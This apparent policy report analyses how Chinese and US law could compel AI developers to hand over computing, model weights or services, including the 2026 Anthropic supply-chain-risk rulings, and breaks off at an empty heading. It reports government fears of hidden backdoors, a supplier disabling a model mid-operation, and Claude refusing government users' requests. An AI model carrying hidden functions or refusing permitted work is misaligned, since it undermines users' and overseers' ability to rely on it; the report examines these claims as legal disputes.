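Article 7 of the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires any organisation or citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work in accordance with the law". They must also keep secret what they learn about it, and the state undertakes to protect those who help. The duty already applies to AI developers, as it does to all other organisations, and doesn't depend on an emergency or a designation.

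On paper, the duty in Article 7 is limited to intelligence work. That could include handing over a foreign user's conversations with a chatbot, but it wouldn't naturally include reserving 2,000 chips for army logistics. The phrase "in accordance with the law" could mean that an agency needs a specific legal power for each demand, but it could also mean very little in practice if no independent court reviews the demands. Article 7 doesn't define assistance, so it's unclear whether an agency could demand a model's weights or have a developer build in a hidden function.

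*China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a paper published by Canada's intelligence service, finds that the law codifies existing practice and adds some new principles. If so, Article 7 is useful evidence of what the state expects from companies, but repealing it might not change much.

### What mobilisation adds

China revised its National Defense Mobilization Law on 28 August 2026, and the new version took effect on 1 October. The text printed in People's Daily's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026) defines mobilisation as turning economic and social strength into defence strength, in response to threats to sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests". A trade embargo could count as a threat to development interests.

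The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, decides whether to mobilise all or part of the country. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the government and the Central Military Commission can act without waiting for the committee's decision, reporting to it at the same time. China's strongest powers, like the EU's, must be activated, but mobilisation has no six-month limit and ends when the authorities decide that the threat has passed.

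The April draft of the revision, NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), would let governments from county level upwards requisition civilian resources once the state has decided to mobilise, if its reserves can't meet the need in time. Civilian resources include facilities, equipment, premises and other goods that organisations or individuals own or use. A military unit would have to submit a request to the government, which would register what it requisitions and give the owner a receipt. The draft exempts household necessities, homes, nurseries, care institutions and anything that other laws exempt.

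Chips and data centres clearly fit the draft's definition of civilian resources. Model weights fit less well, because the definition lists physical things and the Chinese term for "other goods" usually means supplies or materials. Officials who requisitioned a data centre would probably find a copy of the weights on its machines, but they would still need the developer's engineers to get much use out of a complicated system.

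The adopted law added "expropriation" to the title of the requisition chapter. In Focus Taiwan's *China defense mobilization law signals preparations for full-scale conflict*, Yang Tai-yuan, who chairs a Taiwanese security company, says the word implies confiscation and is more forcible than "requisition". But Article 51 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), as published by China Daily, already let the state "expropriate or requisition" property for mobilisation, so the change is smaller than it looks.

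Another part of the draft may matter more to AI developers. After mobilisation, companies that supply technology, data or software to organisations doing military research, production or repairs would have to serve those organisations first. If a missile manufacturer uses a developer's coding model, the developer would have to serve the manufacturer before all its civilian customers. A US rated order also passes down the supply chain, but someone has to rate each purchase, whereas the Chinese duty would apply to every such supplier at once.

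Some duties apply in peacetime. Organisations must complete the preparations the law assigns to them, and must answer truthfully and completely if the government surveys their mobilisation potential. Those with military production tasks must also stockpile what they need, which in the draft includes data and software. The Thai news site RYT9, citing the Japanese agency Kyodo, reported on 1 October that the law in force also requires reserves of data and software. It also expected the law to cover foreign companies operating in China. Under the draft, an organisation that refuses a duty first gets an order to comply. The government can then force it to perform the duty and impose a fine, though the draft doesn't set the amount.

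Some commentary overstates the law. *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), from Datenna, a company that sells intelligence about Chinese businesses, claims that Article 8 brings AI "explicitly" into the mobilisation system. Article 8 promotes "advanced technologies" and "emerging fields" but never mentions AI. Datenna also claims that Article 7 removes any meaningful legal barrier between a company's data and the military. Article 7 lets the state collect data closely related to mobilisation "in accordance with law", which is a wide power but does not cover all of a company's data.

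Hoffman argues more carefully in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* that models such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, are subject to a legal system that treats them as assets the state can mobilise. The law supports that conclusion. But her evidence comes from the draft and from articles in the military's newspaper, so it shows what powers officials want and doesn't establish that they have ever requisitioned a model.

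### Steering computing capacity without an order

China can influence where private companies build data centres, and whom they serve, without mobilising. Its national plan for 2026 to 2030 (NPC Observer, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*, 2026) has a chapter on the efficient supply of computing power, algorithms and data. The National Integrated Computing Network, introduced in the first section, is meant to pool the capacity of public and private data centres. Since 2022, the related Eastern Data, Western Computing programme has encouraged companies to build in eight hub regions, several of them in the west, where land and electricity are cheaper.

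The plan works mostly through things a provider needs anyway, so a company can follow it without being ordered to. Suppose a Chinese cloud company wants to install 100,000 chips. Near Shanghai, it may struggle to get approval for the electricity. In a western hub, local officials may offer quick approval, cheap power and a good network connection. If the company then joins a public platform for selling computing, it gets customers it wouldn't otherwise reach, and officials can see how much spare capacity it has.

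The platform could also make a later order much easier, because a Chinese official might already have a good idea of how many of a company's chips are idle. An American official who wants to know this about Halden has to ask, perhaps using the DPA's information power.

Spare chips pooled across eight regions can't work as a single machine, because they lack the very fast connections that a large training run needs. They are better suited to many small jobs, such as running finished models for users who can tolerate a short delay.

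### The export controls proposed in October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft applies to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese developer could therefore serve customers in Singapore from a data centre in China without a licence, but would need one to put a restricted model on a server in Singapore.

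The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

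These controls don't require a developer to supply the state with anything. But a company that needs a licence to expand abroad has a reason to stay on good terms with the ministry that issues it, and officials learn from registration which technologies are leaving the country. The US government uses its export controls in a similar way, as a later section describes.

### Whether Chinese companies can refuse

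Many foreign governments and security analysts assume that a Chinese company can't refuse a request from the state. The laws are broad, companies must keep the state's demands secret, and a company is unlikely to win in court against the security services. Datenna tells its clients that a Chinese company's data is "clearly" not out of the military's reach.

Direct evidence of how China uses these powers is scarce. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) describes a Reuters report that the shipping group COSCO has had an intelligence partnership with the Chinese state for decades. COSCO and the Chinese embassy in Washington denied it. Even if the report is right, it shows little about how a private AI developer would respond, because COSCO is state-owned.

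Research finds that Chinese technology companies bargain with the government more than the laws suggest. In her 2024 book *High Wire*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes how companies lobby and resist regulators during long lenient periods, until the leadership orders a sudden crackdown. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give their customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. In 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, and later made it restructure under the central bank's supervision. Those measures had several causes, but they show how quickly a company can lose its bargaining power.

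The mobilisation system also has weaknesses. Thorne (2024), in testimony to a US congressional commission, described it as a complex bureaucracy that has difficulty tracking national resources. Officials who don't know what a company has will need the company's help to find out. Richter and Wang (2025), in *China’s Transition to a War-Oriented National Defense Mobilization System*, write that the system spent years on emergency response and economic subsidies before the leadership began to prepare it for war. The 2026 revision is partly an attempt to fix such problems, so evidence from before October may understate what officials can now do.

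The two views conflict less if they concern different kinds of demand. A company can probably delay or narrow a request from an ordinary regulator, especially when the request would cost it money and other agencies support it in resisting. It is much less able to do so if the security services want one customer's records and the leadership supports them. There seems to be no public record of a private AI developer refusing or complying with a demand under the National Intelligence Law.

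If a Chinese developer has published its model's weights, a foreign company can run the model on its own servers. The developer then never receives the conversations that an intelligence agency might want. The company would still have to check the model itself for hidden behaviour, which is much harder.

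## Taking control of facilities, and paying for it

The United States has no general power to requisition a data centre. Congress wrote the nearest equivalents for factories that refuse military orders, communications networks in wartime and foreign-owned property. A president who wanted to take over Halden Compute's data centre or Tarn Labs' model would have to apply one of these statutes to an AI company, ask Congress for a new one, or act without one, as President Truman did when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

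### A plant that refuses a military order

The president can use section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 (*Utilization of industry* in the U.S. Code) without a war or a declared emergency. The section also has no expiry date, so the government could use it even if the Defense Production Act (DPA) lapsed. The president first orders "articles or materials" from a company that can produce them. If the company refuses, delivers late or supplies the wrong thing, the president can take immediate possession of any "plant, mine, or other facility" it has, and a government agency can run it to produce those goods. Wilful refusal is a felony punishable by up to three years in prison, compared with one year under the DPA.

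The government therefore has to place an order before it can seize anything, and Congress must have authorised buying those goods exclusively for the armed forces or for the nuclear programme. An order worth more than $25 million also requires written notice to the armed services committees and a 60-day wait while Congress is in session. Halden's 600,000 accelerator-hours a day for 30 days would cost $36 million at $2 an hour, so that order would have to wait. The section also lets either house veto the order. The Supreme Court ruled one-house vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), but the notice and waiting requirements probably still apply.

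A data centre easily counts as an "other facility", but section 18 lets the government order only articles and materials, and chip time is a service. Congress included services when it wrote the DPA two years later, so it is hard to argue that it also meant to include them in section 18. A file of model weights isn't obviously an article either. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC*, a 2015 case about imported dental models, a federal appeals court held that "articles" in the Tariff Act means material things and not digital data.

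The government could get around this by ordering a server with the model already installed, which is an article on any reading. If Tarn refused, the president could seize Tarn's premises. But the power covers only the facilities of the company that refused, and Tarn's model runs on Halden's chips.

A related power in the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* provision applies only during war or when war is imminent. It covers "products or materials", so it has the same gap.

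### Communications facilities in an emergency

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president separate powers over radio and wire facilities, under different conditions. The president can close radio stations or put them under a department's control after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency. In an opinion, the Justice Department interpreted this as allowing the president to take over the country's radio stations or stop particular messages from leaving the country. For wire facilities, the president must proclaim a war or threat of war involving the United States, and control ends no later than six months after the war or threat does. Congress added the wire power in 1942. According to a congressional report on the proposal, an earlier power from the First World War was no longer in force.

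The easier trigger is therefore of little use against a data centre. Every chip emits some radio noise, but the section covers a device that isn't a station only if it could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles.

The wire power fits better. The Act defines wire communication to include equipment and services "incidental" to transmission, which plausibly covers the fibre lines and switches that connect Halden to its customers. An accelerator that trains a model doesn't transmit anything for anyone. One that answers chatbot users comes closer to meeting the definition, but its product is the answer, which the transmission only delivers. The Act's text doesn't cover the model weights at all. The government would have a good case for cutting Halden off from the network during a war but a poor one for running its chips.

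### Property with a foreign interest

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the main legal basis for US sanctions. Under the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, the president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president can then block, or "direct and compel", the use or transfer of property in which a foreign country or national has any interest.

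If Halden and Tarn have only American owners, lenders and customers, the Act barely applies to them. But suppose a Gulf state's investment fund owns a tenth of Tarn. The government could argue that the fund has an interest in Tarn's weights. Tarn would reply that a company's assets belong to the company, not its shareholders. The word "any" helps the government, which could probably freeze some dealings between Tarn and the fund.

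Taking the model away from Tarn would be much harder. The Act lets the president confiscate property only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only from foreigners who took part. An order compelling Tarn to let the government use the weights might avoid that limit, but it would rest on a few general words. *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) is a bad sign for that argument. The U.S. Supreme Court held in February that the president's power to "regulate" imports under this Act doesn't include tariffs. Three justices added that the major questions doctrine applies to emergency statutes too. The government could point out that the Act does contain the words "compel" and "use", but not "tariff".

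| Power | What has to happen first | A data centre | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 18 | A company refuses or fails to fill a military order for goods | Covered as a facility, but an order for chip time probably isn't valid | Doubtful, unless the government orders them on a physical machine |
| Section 706, wire | The president proclaims a war or threat of war | Network equipment probably; AI chips probably not | No |
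| IEEPA | The president declares an emergency over a foreign threat | Only with a foreign interest, and more easily frozen than taken over | The same |

### Why Truman lost the steel mills

During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. A few hours before it was due to begin, President Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Very little changed inside the mills. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Sawyer told the companies' presidents to carry on as operating managers for the United States, and Truman's order let the companies keep paying dividends.

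The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district court ruled for them on 30 April, and on 2 June the Supreme Court held the seizure unlawful by six votes to three. Truman had relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief, but the court found that neither role gave him the right to take private property to keep production going. Two statutes, one of them the DPA, did allow seizures, but the government admitted that it hadn't met their conditions. It had called the DPA's requisition procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Congress let that requisition power lapse in 1953, so nobody can use it on Halden now.

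Lawyers mostly remember the case for a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, sorted presidential actions by their relation to what Congress has decided:

- With Congress's authorisation, the president's power is at its greatest. A seizure under a statute would enjoy "the strongest of presumptions", and anyone attacking it would carry a heavy burden.
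- Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, there is a "zone of twilight", and the result tends to depend on events more than on legal theory.
- Against Congress's expressed or implied will, the president has only whatever constitutional power is left after subtracting Congress's, and courts should be cautious about accepting it.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group. Congress had provided several procedures for obtaining industrial property, and Truman had used none of them. Congress had also rejected a proposal in 1947 to let the government seize plants in labour disputes.

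A president who seized Halden after it refused a valid section 18 order would be in the first group. Without a statute, government lawyers would try to place the seizure in the second group, the "twilight zone". They could argue that Congress left the question open because the old laws deal with goods and it never considered computing services. Halden would answer that Congress has legislated repeatedly on how to take industrial facilities, included services in the DPA, and deliberately dropped the DPA's requisition power. Halden has the better argument, at least in peacetime. During an attack, a judge might well be more willing to accept the government's argument.

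Jackson had been attorney general in June 1941, when President Roosevelt seized North American Aviation's strikebound California plant. The Army returned the plant within a month, and the company went on to build thousands of wartime aircraft. Jackson refused to treat that seizure as a precedent because he found the differences between the two cases decisive. He also suspected that the Constitution's framers left out broad emergency powers because such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

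### A laundry in Omaha

The Army's wartime takeover of the Kimball Laundry is a smaller case but a better guide to what might happen to Halden. In November 1942 the Army went to court to condemn the company's Omaha plant for temporary use. Condemnation is the ordinary legal process by which a government buys property from an unwilling owner, and Jackson listed it among the options Truman had. The Army washed soldiers' clothes at the plant until 1946, with most of the company's roughly 180 employees still working there.

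The company got its plant back, but it had no other plant during those years and had stopped serving its customers. It wanted compensation for the loss of those customers as well as rent for the building. In 1949 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the company could recover for its customer routes, to the extent that a buyer of the business would have paid for them.

### Owning shares

A government that buys shares in a company gets a shareholder's rights, which are usually much weaker than the powers it gets from a seizure. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to buy up to 433.3 million shares in the chip maker Intel, a 9.9% stake, for about $8.9 billion. The government had already committed this money through grants and a defence programme.

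According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the securities regulator, the Commerce Department must generally vote its shares as Intel's board recommends. It can vote freely on a few matters, such as a proposal that would seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. An Intel press release adds that the government has no board seat and no governance or information rights. OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) reports that the commerce secretary described the shares as non-voting, although the filing describes limited voting rights.

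The toughest term is the warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a fixed price. If Intel's ownership of its chip-making business falls below 51% within five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. This furthers one of the government's policy goals by making it expensive for Intel to sell its factories, but it gives the government no say in how they run.

A similar stake in Tarn wouldn't entitle the defence department to the model or to any chip time. It wouldn't entitle officials to see test results either, though the DPA's information power might. The stake would still bring informal influence. OPB reports that some analysts wondered whether companies would buy Intel's chips to please the president. Intel warned investors that its new shareholder also makes the laws Intel operates under, and that foreign governments might impose new restrictions on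 the company, which made 76% of its 2024 revenue abroad.

Proposals for AI companies range from token stakes to near control. Reuters' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (2026) lists government representatives on boards, targeted taxes, and federal funding in exchange for equity. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately pitched a government stake to officials before Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill in June for a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. According to The Next Web, the government would use the shares from the Sanders bill to gain board seats and block decisions it considered harmful. With half the votes it could do that, but it would still have to work through the board and couldn't take the model weights directly.

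The Intel deal relied on the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that funds semiconductor factories. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that a deal with AI developers would probably need a new act of Congress. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue for full public ownership if investors turn away from the two companies. A takeover would be cheapest at that point, because compensation depends on what buyers would pay for the companies.

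### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". This applies to goods as well as land. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that requiring farmers to hand over part of their raisin crop was a taking. Taking over Halden's chips, even for a month, would almost certainly be a taking too.

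An ordinary rated order usually isn't a taking, because the government pays the supplier's normal price. But the supplier has a claim if the government insists on paying less than the property is worth. Section 18 separately requires the government to pay "fair and just compensation" for goods, and rent for a seized plant.

Courts normally award market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller at the time of the taking. They exclude any increase caused by the government's own demand. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court ruled that the owner of a requisitioned tugboat could not collect the part of its market price that came from the government's wartime need for tugs.

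A company that lets an unlawful seizure happen may not be able to collect compensation later. In the steel case, the government argued that the mills could claim full compensation afterwards. The court replied that its earlier decisions cast doubt on this when officials take property without legal authority. This is a strong reason to seek an injunction at once.

Section 706 has its own procedure for compensation. The president certifies an amount, and an owner who rejects it receives 75% of it and can sue for the rest of what it believes it is owed. If the president certified $64.8 million, the owner could accept it, or take $48.6 million now and sue for more. A company with loans to repay might find it hard to turn down the full certified amount, even if a court might award more.

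### What 360,000 hours a day are worth

Suppose the government takes 360,000 accelerator-hours a day from Halden for 90 days. It pays $2 per accelerator-hour, the price in Halden's older contracts, while new customers pay $3.

360,000 × ($3 − $2) = $360,000 a day

$360,000 × 90 = $32.4 million

If Halden could have sold those hours at $3, it has a good claim to the whole $32.4 million, plus interest. But if the government's own buying of chip time added 40 cents to that price, a court following *Cors* would exclude the 40 cents, and Halden would get 60 cents an hour, or $19.4 million.

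Halden would have a weaker claim if it had already promised the hours to customers at $2, because it would have received $2 either way. Its customers would lose the extra dollar instead. Tarn, which loses 40,000 hours a day, would have to pay $3 elsewhere for computing it had booked at $2, an extra $3.6 million over the 90 days. The DPA's liability shield may stop Tarn from suing Halden, in which case it would have to sue the government.

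Two Supreme Court cases about First World War requisitions reached opposite results on whether the government owed compensation to a business that lost its supply. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel maker's entire output, and a customer with a contract to buy steel below the market price received no compensation. The court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the government had requisitioned a power company's electricity, which cut off a paper mill with a right to draw water from the same canal. The mill won because the government had in effect taken its water.

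Tarn's chances of compensation depend on its contract. If it leases particular machines for its exclusive use, it resembles the paper mill. If it has bought a quantity of chip time that Halden can supply from any rack, it resembles the steel customer and probably bears the loss itself. A developer negotiating with a cloud company may want to consider this before signing.

Compensation is even harder to get for a training run that fails because the government took the chips. If Tarn lost $20 million of earlier work this way, it would probably recover none of it, because courts usually treat such losses as consequences of a taking rather than as property taken.

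### Pricing weights and lost customers

Model weights are most likely protected as trade secrets. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, in a case about data that a pesticide maker had given to regulators. If the government copies Tarn's weights, Tarn still has them and can go on selling access, but it has lost the ability to keep everyone else out.

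If the copy stays on a classified network, a court might award a licence fee, meaning what the government would have paid for the right to run the model. Few comparable deals exist, since developers sell access and very rarely hand over the weights of their best models. The cost of training is a poor substitute, because an expensive model can be a bad one. Courts generally use the value on the day of the taking, which might be billions in March and far less in June if a rival has released a better model by then. If the government's copy leaks, the model is no longer secret, and Tarn could lose most of its value as a company. Tarn would then have to show that the loss was part of the taking and not just the result of someone's carelessness.

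In an ordinary condemnation, courts don't award compensation for lost customers, because the owner keeps the business and can move it. Kimball could recover for lost customers because the Army was occupying the only place where it could serve them. Halden could use that argument if the government took its whole data centre. With only a quarter of its chips gone, Halden is still in business and would struggle to prove that a customer left because of the seizure.

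### Keeping a seized model useful

Seizing a whole facility to get part of its output is expensive. Halden's data centre produces 2.4 million accelerator-hours a day. If the department needs only 600,000 of them but takes the whole building, it could owe rent on four times the capacity it needs, while the hospitals and banks that also use the site look for computing elsewhere.

The steel mills and the laundry kept running because the people who knew how to run them stayed. AI researchers are freer to leave. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier developer, points out that California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements and that many senior researchers are already rich. jhallard imagines the government forcing a developer to remove a model's refusals. In this scenario, the staff first slow down and write more memos to protect themselves,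 so the altered model takes twice as long as usual. Then a few key people leave, probably beginning with senior safety researchers. Investors get nervous, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

This thought experiment assumes that each setback leads to the next, but some of its premises have better support. Meta recruited leading researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but it still hadn't caught up with the top American developers when jhallard wrote in early 2026. If hiring willing experts doesn't reliably produce a team that works, seizing an unwilling team probably won't either. The Cairo Review expects the same difficulty in China, where a nationalised developer could lose its best researchers and fall behind despite privileged access to state computing.

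A government that only wants to run an existing model needs less help. With the weights, the software that serves them and a few competent engineers, it could keep a seized model working for months. To improve the model, the engineers would also need the training data, the testing tools, the records of what had already failed, and some knowledge held only by people who had resigned. jhallard calls a model obtained this way a depreciating asset that would fall behind the frontier within a quarter.

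The essay also contains the best argument against its own conclusion. As developers automate more of their research, they depend on fewer people, and a government that controls the executives and the computers may eventually control most of what matters. On that view, a government could lose much less by taking over a developer later. But an official who wants the model for an emergency this month can't wait.

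## Exclusion from contracts and export controls as pressure to cooperate

A government that doesn't want to run an AI company itself can pressure the company to cooperate by reducing its revenue. It can stop buying from the company, stop government contractors from using the company's products, or restrict the company's sales abroad. The company can keep refusing as long as it can afford the lost revenue.

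Suppose Tarn Labs, the invented developer, earns $1 billion a year, including $50 million from the defence department, $200 million from companies that also hold defence contracts, and $300 million from foreign customers. If the department stops buying, Tarn loses $50 million. If the department also bars contractors from using Tarn's model in defence work, and a quarter of their use is for such work, Tarn loses another $50 million. If contractors have to choose between Tarn and the department, most of the $200 million is at risk, and an export ban would threaten the foreign $300 million too. Most of the pressure therefore depends on whether the government can lawfully control what Tarn's other customers do.

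### The two exclusion statutes

The government may choose its own suppliers, but it needs a statute to exclude a supplier from its contractors' work as well. In March 2026 it used two such statutes against Anthropic. Congress first passed one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in the defence authorisation law for 2011 because it feared attacks through a globalised technology industry. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The comparison below draws on the two main rulings in the litigation: the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

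| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defence secretary and a few other officials | The head of an agency |
| Definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | "Any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Written findings | The exclusion is necessary to protect national security by reducing the risk, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two, plus a statement of which kinds of exclusion the agency may use |
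| Notice | To committees of Congress, with a discussion of the less intrusive measures considered | To the supplier, with a chance to respond first, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
| Reach | The department's national security systems and technology bought for them | The agency's technology contracts, and subcontracts for the agency's work |
| Court | A district court, under general administrative law | The D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

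The requirement about less intrusive measures should stop an agency from excluding a supplier when a milder measure would be enough. For an AI model, milder measures might include testing each new version more thoroughly, keeping the model out of weapons systems, or letting the contract end.

Both statutes limit a company's access to the courts. Under § 3252, if the department restricts disclosure of its reasons, the law appears to bar any federal court from reviewing its action. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, argued that Anthropic had several independent ways around that bar. The bar ended up not mattering because the government filed its entire record publicly. Section 4713 allows review in only one court, so Anthropic had to fight the same dispute in two courts.

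### From two posts to two designations

After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's ultimatum, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. He announced this on social media at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Hegseth posted that the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred military contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

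Afterwards, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic, warned in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March. Anthropic received notices under the two statutes on 4 March, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 5 March, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

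Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, issued a preliminary injunction against the president's directive, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation. The injunction didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from moving to other suppliers by lawful means.

The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war, but they agreed to hear the case quickly. For the next five months, one designation was blocked while the other stayed in force. According to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon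 Designation* (Foretek, 2026), the Pentagon reaffirmed the § 4713 designation on 3 June, so Anthropic filed another petition and the court joined the two petitions.

### Judge Lin's judgment

Judge Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. The judgment rests on both the Constitution and § 3252, and its main finding is that the government punished Anthropic for its public statements.

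To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Much of the evidence came from the government's own documents. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

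The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. Lin found that the government hadn't proved this. The two restrictions had been in place throughout the relationship, yet the department had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million. Nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern before the dispute became public.

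Lin read the statute's terms "adversary", "sabotage" and "subvert" as covering covert attacks, which are very different from a supplier openly insisting on a contract term, even if that infuriates the customer. The record stated that there were no less intrusive measures but did not discuss any. The department's rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who runs research and engineering, had supplied it while also negotiating with the company.

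Anthropic's witnesses explained that a deployed Claude model doesn't change on its own, that the company can't access it or switch it off on the military's systems, and that the department tests each new model before using it. The government produced no evidence to rebut this and dropped its claim about interference during an operation. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. Lin accepted that this was possible in theory but noted that many defence software suppliers could do the same.

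This mistake also mattered to the due process claim, because Anthropic could have corrected it quickly if the department had shown the company its reasons beforehand. Lin held that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to that chance, because the government had damaged the company's reputation and removed its right to compete for contracts without showing that it needed to act urgently.

The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity and didn't defend it, but never withdrew the post. Lin set aside the ban and the § 3252 designation, and also decided to issue a permanent injunction. Anthropic lost one argument, that the president had no constitutional power to tell agencies to stop using its products, mainly because it hadn't developed the argument enough.

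### The D.C. Circuit's decision

A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the terms beside it in the definition, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", show that Congress meant hostile acts. Katsas disagreed, and the petition for rehearing quotes the majority as reading the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains it to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a partisan account that quotes the opinion, reports that Katsas had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant. The statute applies to what a supplier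 does to a product, regardless of motive.

Katsas then linked the contract to Claude's training. A model can be trained to refuse requests that a usage policy only prohibits. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the court reasoned that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contract through training, so the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage". The court cited cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests, and the dispute over its use in an overseas operation.

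This evidence looks weaker in Lin's account. Lin discusses one episode of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an Anthropic executive, talking to another supplier, questioned the use of Claude. Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that the government had abandoned its claim about models already deployed. The D.C. Circuit found Anthropic's control over training and its theoretical ability to send out updates sufficient to uphold the designation.

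The majority also accepted that no less intrusive measure would be enough. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the judges credited Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. They doubted that the label had done much extra harm, since investors reportedly valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion by then. The majority held that a later hearing satisfied due process because the government needed to act quickly. On free speech, it found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and noted that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation.

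Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, applying a standard rule that a general phrase at the end of a statutory list takes its meaning from the specific items before it. "Otherwise manipulate" would then cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor that enforces a lawful restriction must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

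Henderson has the better reading of the definition as a whole, though the majority is right that "any person" is plainly broader than "adversary". If any deliberate choice about how a product works counts as manipulation, Congress had no reason to mention functions introduced "maliciously", because introducing any function would already be covered. The majority's reading also covers ordinary products. As National Law Review observes, a software company that can cut off customers for not paying can "deny" the government a service, and one that sends out updates can "manipulate" it. An agency would still have to find the exclusion necessary and rule out milder measures, but the court deferred so readily on those findings that these requirements offer suppliers little protection.

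### How both rulings can stand

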